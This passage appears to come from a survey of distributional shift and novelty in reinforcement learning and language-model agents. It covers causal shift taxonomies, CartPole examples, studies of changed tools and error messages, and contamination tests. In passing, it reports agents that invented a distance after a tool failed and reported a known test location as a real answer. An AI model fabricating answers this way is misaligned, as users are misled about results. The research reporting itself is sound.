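Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, carry the method of the older shift categories over to sequential decisions. They split the process that generates an agent's experience into factors and classify a shift by the factor that changed. For the first step of an episode, with $o$ for the observation and $r$ for the reward, the factors are

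$$p(s_0)\;p(o \mid s_0)\;\pi(a \mid o)\;p(s' \mid s_0,a)\;p(r \mid s_0,a,s')$$

The following table applies them to CartPole.

| Component that changes | Example in CartPole | Place in the novelty framework |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | the pole starts at a lean of eight degrees | no novelty under the CartPole dissimilarity |
| Observation mechanism | the angle sensor reads two degrees too high | changed perceptual operator |
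| Policy implementation | the agent's network runs on less precise hardware | changed agent, which need not involve any novelty |
| Transition dynamics | a horizontal force acts on the cart | world novelty |
| Reward mechanism | staying near the centre earns extra reward | a different task |

The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen. In *out-of-distribution generalisation*, the change happens between training and evaluation, and the agent doesn't learn any further. In *non-stationary adaptation*, it happens while the agent is still learning. A combined regime includes both kinds of change.

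Wibowo and colleagues treat a change in the states an agent visits as an effect of a shift, not as a source. This distinguishes a new horizontal force from the unfamiliar positions it causes. But it leaves them without a category for the agent that copied an expert and drifted into unfamiliar states, because none of the five components changed. Wibowo and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for agents that learn from a fixed dataset recorded under another policy, and leave it to future work.

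The boundaries between components depend on what the state includes. An earlier version of the paper classed the different maze layouts in one study as a change in transition dynamics, and the revised version classes them as a change in initial states. A new maze changes only the initial state if the layout is part of the state, and changes the transition dynamics if it isn't.

Some shifts are also hard to attribute from data. Wibowo and colleagues note that two changes may offset each other and leave the distribution of observations the same. If the pole starts leaning two degrees to the right and the sensor reads two degrees too far left, the first reading is normal.

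### Testing the taxonomy

Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let learning continue. They summarised the outcome in a *shift adaptation score*:

$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{final}\,Z_{end}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{rec}}{H_{post}}\,(1-\Delta_{rec})(1-Z_{end})}$$

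$Z_{final}$ combines performance before and after the change, and $Z_{end}$ is performance at the end of the test. $T_{rec}$ is the recovery time, $H_{post}$ is the length of the period after the change, and $\Delta_{rec}$ is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. The best possible score is 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Changed component | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
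| Initial-state distribution | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward mechanism | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN scored highest when the transition dynamics changed and lowest when the starting states changed, whereas A2C and PPO scored lowest when the dynamics changed. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of shift doesn't imply robustness to another. They caution that results varied substantially between runs and that several of the differences are small compared with this variation.

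Chen and colleagues found similar results in a much larger study, which used 273 configurations of disturbances to test 17 algorithms designed for robustness. These algorithms did better on average than standard ones, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew stronger. The kind of shift an algorithm was supposed to handle did not reliably predict where it did well.

A deeper fall can raise the score, because a larger rebound reduces the penalty. For example, two agents could both end at 0.8, have a $Z_{final}$ of 0.8 and never reach the recovery target. If one falls to 0.2 on the way and the other only to 0.7, the first scores 0.74 and the second 0.68. In practice, a deeper fall would usually lower $Z_{final}$ too.

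PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after the change in policy implementation, presumably because the agent was still learning the task. The measure of immediate impact was almost zero in all fifteen cases, even for DQN under the observation shift, where average success later fell by 0.52. The success rate may have been a running average, which would delay the visible drop.

The earlier version of the paper used only DQN, with one run per condition. One test of a frozen policy changed the reward to depend on reaching the goal within a deadline, such as 26 steps. A frozen policy moves the same way whatever the reward, so the success rate collapsed only because the standard for success had changed.

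That version also includes a worked example meant to show how less precise hardware might change an agent's choice. In it, 8-bit arithmetic reverses the ranking of two actions, but only because the calculation adds one term at the wrong scale. With consistent scaling, the actions score about −0.125 and −0.386, almost the same as at full precision, and the agent makes the same choice. Lower precision can still reverse the ranking when two actions have close scores.

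### What the five components leave out

The taxonomy covers changes in the world and in the perceptual operator. It also covers changes in rewards and in the agent's hardware, for which the novelty framework has no separate category. But like dataset shift, the taxonomy has no equivalent of the dissimilarity threshold, so a change in gravity counts as a shift even if it doesn't affect the agent's performance.

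The evaluation measures performance on a fixed scale and compares it with the agent's own past and with runs that have no shift, but not with the best possible policy under the new conditions. Regret measures the shortfall from that policy. If CartPole's push becomes too weak to hold up the pole, every agent will have a low adaptation score but zero regret. If lava becomes harmless, an agent that keeps to its old route can retain a perfect success rate and a score of 1, but it will have positive regret because a better route exists. The earlier version of the paper suggested detecting unannounced shifts by a fall in performance, for example to below 80% of its recent average. This would miss both the harmless lava and a moderate change in gravity.

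Like the older shift categories, the taxonomy leaves out whether the agent itself judges a change to be novel. If an agent's actions do not include reporting a change in the physics, two agents can match in all five factors even though the change is an agent novelty for only one of them.

The taxonomy and the framework also differ on conditions that return, as with the shop's customers every December. If a fan beside the track pushes the cart to the right every afternoon, each start of the fan is another shift under the taxonomy, but only the first is a world novelty under the framework.

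## Language-model agents with changed tools and unknown training data

In CartPole, the agent has the same two pushes before and after the forces change. A language-model agent acts by writing *tool calls*, short texts that tell another program to look up or calculate something. A software update can rename or replace that program or change the form of its answers, and a call that worked before may then be invalid. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (July 2026), Lv, Wu and colleagues made such changes one at a time and measured how often two trained agents still completed their tasks.

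### Twelve tools and two agents

The agents answered questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools, each of which turns one kind of information into another. To find the phone number of a named place, an agent looks up the place's coordinates by name, then uses the coordinates to look up the number. The researchers replaced names and phone numbers with random strings, so the model could not know the answers from earlier training. They used 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing, with separate databases.

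Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. One learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, imitating recorded solutions in which every call succeeded. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and well-formed output.

The study defines four dimensions of shift. For *queries*, a language model rewrote the requests as vague questions or buried them in small talk. For *actions*, the researchers renamed tools, gave them random identifiers, or kept a familiar name but changed what the tool did. They also changed a price rule, merged two tools into one, and reversed the order in which tools depend on each other. For *observations*, tools returned plain text instead of structured data, an empty result, an error, or a message with new instructions. For *domains*, the researchers changed all three together by turning the place tools into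 medical ones with the same pattern of dependencies.

The table gives the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly at the end of training. Where the study changed three tools separately, the figure is the average of the three results.

| Change | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request buried in small talk | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Random tool name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
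| Familiar name, different function | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Reversed dependencies | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Results in plain text | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Empty result | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error that names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Medical domain | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Reinforcement learning produced the more robust agent in most tests, but small talk lowered that agent's score by 30 points and the fine-tuned agent's by only seven. These results come from one small model, so they are weak evidence of how often the strongest current agents fail. Lv and colleagues repeated part of the study, replacing one tool with a real driving-distance service, and found the same patterns.

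The percentages cover all 880 questions, including those that do not need the changed tool, so they understate the effect on questions that do. Distance questions make up about 28% of the data. When the distance tool was changed to require a new code, as its error message stated, the fine-tuned agent's accuracy fell by 24 points, so it began to get most of those questions wrong. The other agent immediately retried the call with the new code, but its accuracy still fell by 23 points, for unclear reasons.

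### How a shift cascades

Lv and colleagues argue that shifts *cascade* through an agent's work, unlike the independent changes that a classifier meets. Write $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, which contains the request and all earlier calls and replies. The agent chooses a call $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, receives an observation $o_t$, and adds both to the history:

$$P(h_{t+1}) = P(h_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

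A change in the last factor at one step alters the distribution of every later history, even if all the other tools work as before. Suppose the coordinate tool returns the wrong coordinates. The agent then passes them to the distance tool, which returns the wrong distance even though it is working correctly.

Errors also cascade in CartPole, but the CartPole agent sees only the current state, while a language model can reread the whole history. An early error message therefore stays available as evidence, and an agent that uses it can stop the cascade. The agent trained by reinforcement learning lost only about two points when an error named a replacement tool. The study reports success for whole tasks, not by the number of steps after the change, so it illustrates cascading but doesn't measure how fast errors grow.

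### The four dimensions in both vocabularies

The shift categories apply to an agent if we treat everything it has read so far, including the list of tools, as the input and the right next tool call as the label.

| Dimension | Shift category | World and observation novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | covariate shift | faux novelty, if the world state records only what the user wants |
| Actions | covariate shift, often with new labels | faux novelty for a new name; both types for a new function |
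| Observations | covariate shift | faux novelty for a new format; both types for a failed tool |
| Domains | covariate shift with new labels | both types |

Nearly every change counts as covariate shift because the changed descriptions and error messages are part of the input. The rule "use the tool whose description fits" still holds, but many of the inputs lie outside the training support. If we instead treat the tool call as the input and the tool's reply as the output, as in CartPole, a failed tool is a concept shift. Neither choice explains why plain-text results did almost no harm while empty ones lowered the fine-tuned agent's score by 27 points.

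The novelty framework distinguishes the two agents better. In one test, the distance tool failed and no alternative existed, so the right response was to decline. The fine-tuned agent treated the error as a normal reply and gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The other agent noted that the tool was unavailable, then sometimes declined and sometimes assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. If we count that remark as entering a state for novel inputs, the error message was an agent novelty for this agent and an ignored novelty for the fine-tuned one. Both agents incurred regret whenever they invented an answer.

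Shift theory is more useful for finding the remedy. The fine-tuning data contained no refusals, so "decline" was a class absent from training. When Lv and colleagues added examples of unrecoverable errors followed by a refusal, along with other disturbances, the refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The rate was near 2% when they added the other disturbances without the refusals. Their method also reduced the losses in other tests, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. For reversed dependencies, the untreated agent's loss is 28 points in their summary but 43 in their detailed results.

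### When the old calls no longer exist

If every tool gets a random name, the old and new sets of valid calls have no member in common. The old policy and a correct new policy are then distributions over different sets, so no density ratio between them is defined. We can merge the two sets, as one extends a label set to include a new class, but then every new call has probability zero under the old policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old is therefore infinite, whether the update changed one letter in each name or replaced all the functions.

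One way to compare policies that use different tools is to define both over the set of all possible texts. A tool call is a string of characters, and a standard language model gives every string some positive probability, so the divergence between the policies can be finite. But comparing strings treats `search_map_coordinates` and `lookup_location_latlong` as different actions even though they do the same job. It also treats a familiar string as the same action even if it now does something else.

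The other way is to identify an action by what it does. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) provides a clear test case in a simulated household. Its first update renames all 13 tools, for example from "Go" to "NavigateTo". The second also merges them into five, each with an extra parameter that selects the operation. An old call now returns "Invalid tool format", but the agent can still carry out the same operations, so by this definition its actions have not changed and it only has to learn a new notation. If a tool fails and has no substitute, however, the agent does lose an operation.

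*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) defines interface drift as change that leaves the tools' operations fixed. It distinguishes changes to a tool's description, to its parameter names, and to the list of available tools. Adding distractor tools caused most of the drop in performance, even though every old call remained valid. A larger action set can therefore make an agent perform worse even when it never needs the added tools.

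They also built a repair program that checks each call against the current tool list and returns any errors to the model. On 200 questions from a standard benchmark, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B under changed tools from 58.0% to 80.5%. The tool changes had turned 45 correct answers into wrong ones, and in all 45 cases the call was visibly invalid or incomplete. The program can detect these errors without training data because it compares each call with the list of valid calls.

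It would not have caught the trap with familiar names. Lv and colleagues changed the coordinate tool's description to say that it returned only a fixed test location. Agents called it anyway, received ordinary-looking coordinates and reported them as the answer. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs, cites a related finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

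### A corpus that nobody can inspect

So far, the comparison has relied on known fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 learned from a much larger body of text, where a name that is new in the sandbox may have been common. For most large models, outsiders know only part of this *pretraining* corpus, so they can't write down the training distribution or check directly whether deployment differs from it. They also lack the model's experience record, and under the novelty framework, the theorist decides whether reading about a broken tool counts as experience of one.

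A partial record still supports one conclusion. If $E'$ is the part of the record $E$ that someone has found, then

$$\min_{w \in E} \mathcal{D}_w(w,\check{w}) \;\le\; \min_{w \in E'} \mathcal{D}_w(w,\check{w})$$

because adding states can only bring the nearest one closer. A match in the known part therefore proves that a state is not novel, while a failed search proves nothing. A partial sample is less helpful for comparing distributions, because a single match says little about how common something was, and the known part may not be representative.

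### The stage-aware definition

In a position paper from May 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, replace the single training distribution with one for each stage of training. The stages usually include pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions with example responses, and further training on human preferences. An input $x$ is out-of-distribution for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution, for example if

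$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

An input is out-of-distribution for the model as a whole if it is out-of-distribution for some training stage that is "operationally relevant" to the task. A coding request in an odd format might be familiar from pretraining but not from instruction tuning. If the model fails on it, the model probably did not follow the instruction, since it has the necessary knowledge.

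The definition applies a threshold to single inputs, so it resembles observation novelty, but with low density instead of large distance. It also has the same weakness, since somebody has to choose the thresholds and decide which stages matter.

Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only some information is available, and unobservable if no sample is available. They claim that the problems of large pretrained models "differ in kind" from earlier ones because training has several stages, its data are partly hidden, and nobody can list in advance the shifts that may occur. They also argue that for some inputs, such as questions about events after training or exact arithmetic with very long numbers, no practical adjustment of the model's parameters is enough. An agent can handle these inputs by searching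 for documents, using a calculator or asking a person.

The unknown training data are the strongest part of this case, since the usual tests for shift need a sample from training. The other parts have precedents. Open-set recognition already dealt with classes that nobody could list, and Storkey's source component shift already covered datasets drawn from several distributions. The limit on adjustment resembles the lack of a fix for concept shift. According to the abstract, the paper proves this limit, but the paper contains only a sketch of the argument, which by the paper's own account would need more precise definitions to be rigorous.

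Wang and colleagues discuss seven objections and officially concede two. One is that agents bring new failures, because searches return wrong documents, tools give wrong outputs and errors compound. The other is that agentic methods do not include all the older ones, although an earlier version of the paper claimed that they did. Decisions about training data, for instance, come before the agent starts work. Wang and colleagues also grant that efficiency needs more research and that many existing systems may not meet their strict definition of an agent.

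A fine-tuned agent in a sandbox ignored an error message it had been shown. This weakens the argument that agents' failures are easier to observe because someone can inspect a document or a tool's output. External tools extend what a model can do, but they also expose it to changes in actions and observations that it would not encounter without them.

### Reference points without the corpus

One way to deal with unknown training data is to study models whose training data are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then introduces typos, which are almost certainly new to that model. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, measures its overlap with the training data of open models and estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of them. It then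 uses this result in an argument about closed models, which works only if their training data are similar to those of open models.

Another response is to write new tasks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, calls purpose-written questions the gold standard for ruling out exposure in training, but adds that changing the characters' names in a familiar puzzle may not make the puzzle new. Deciding whether it does means choosing a dissimilarity function and a threshold. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented language rules and, where possible, pairs of letters or words that are rare in English, on the assumption that these pairs are also rare in training data.

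*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the test items from exposure to the type of task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason about the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may complete a familiar pattern. The next item is new in both cases, so a definition based only on close matches to the item would treat them the same.

Another group of tests uses the model's own behaviour. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies CoDeC, which compares the probability that a model gives to a text with and without other examples from the same dataset. The examples usually make an unfamiliar text more likely but can disrupt a memorised one. A dataset's score is the share of its texts that the examples make less likely. Other tests show the model part of a text and check whether it can supply the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) deals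 with false positives and false negatives in these completion tests. It cites *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, whose title points to one source of false positives. Tests based on the model's behaviour measure something closer to agent novelty than to world novelty, because they detect what the model treats as familiar.

Some researchers define "out-of-distribution" without reference to the training corpus. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines it relative to the prompts used in the experiments. In one task, the standard prompts contain book passages of 10 to 64 words, and a 128-word passage is out-of-distribution even if the model saw the whole book in training.

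### Broken assumptions and present usage

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, cite Boult and colleagues for the idea that novelty is relative to an agent and its task. They study agents that work through a computer's command line. Their program examines a successful solution, finds an unstated assumption behind it, such as a folder being writable, and makes that assumption false. It keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.

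The average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first of three sets of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. On the first set, the models recovered about 72% of the loss on average when the instructions described the change. A read-only folder is surely familiar from pretraining, so it would hardly be novel relative to a record that included the pretraining corpus. It still fits DARPA's definition of novelty because it violates one of the agent's assumptions.

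Most other researchers have extended the language of shift. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes changed tools as conditions outside the training support and trains agents on a wider range of variations. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* applies concept drift to words whose meaning changes, such as a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Zhao includes scoring rules and judges in the distribution that a language-model benchmark defines, so changing the scoring rules is a shift even if the questions stay the same. "Novelty" often means something else. Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, use it for a training signal that rewards an agent for reaching new parts of a program, measured by which code has run. The signal relies on a complete external record, which is possible because the record covers only one program.

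Current researchers can therefore run their experiments without the formal novelty framework. Its central comparison, with a record of the agent's experience, can't be made when a model's training corpus is hidden. Researchers do need the framework's distinction between noticing a change and acting well, which the shift categories don't include. Singh and colleagues divide it further into recognising a change, diagnosing its cause and revising the strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.
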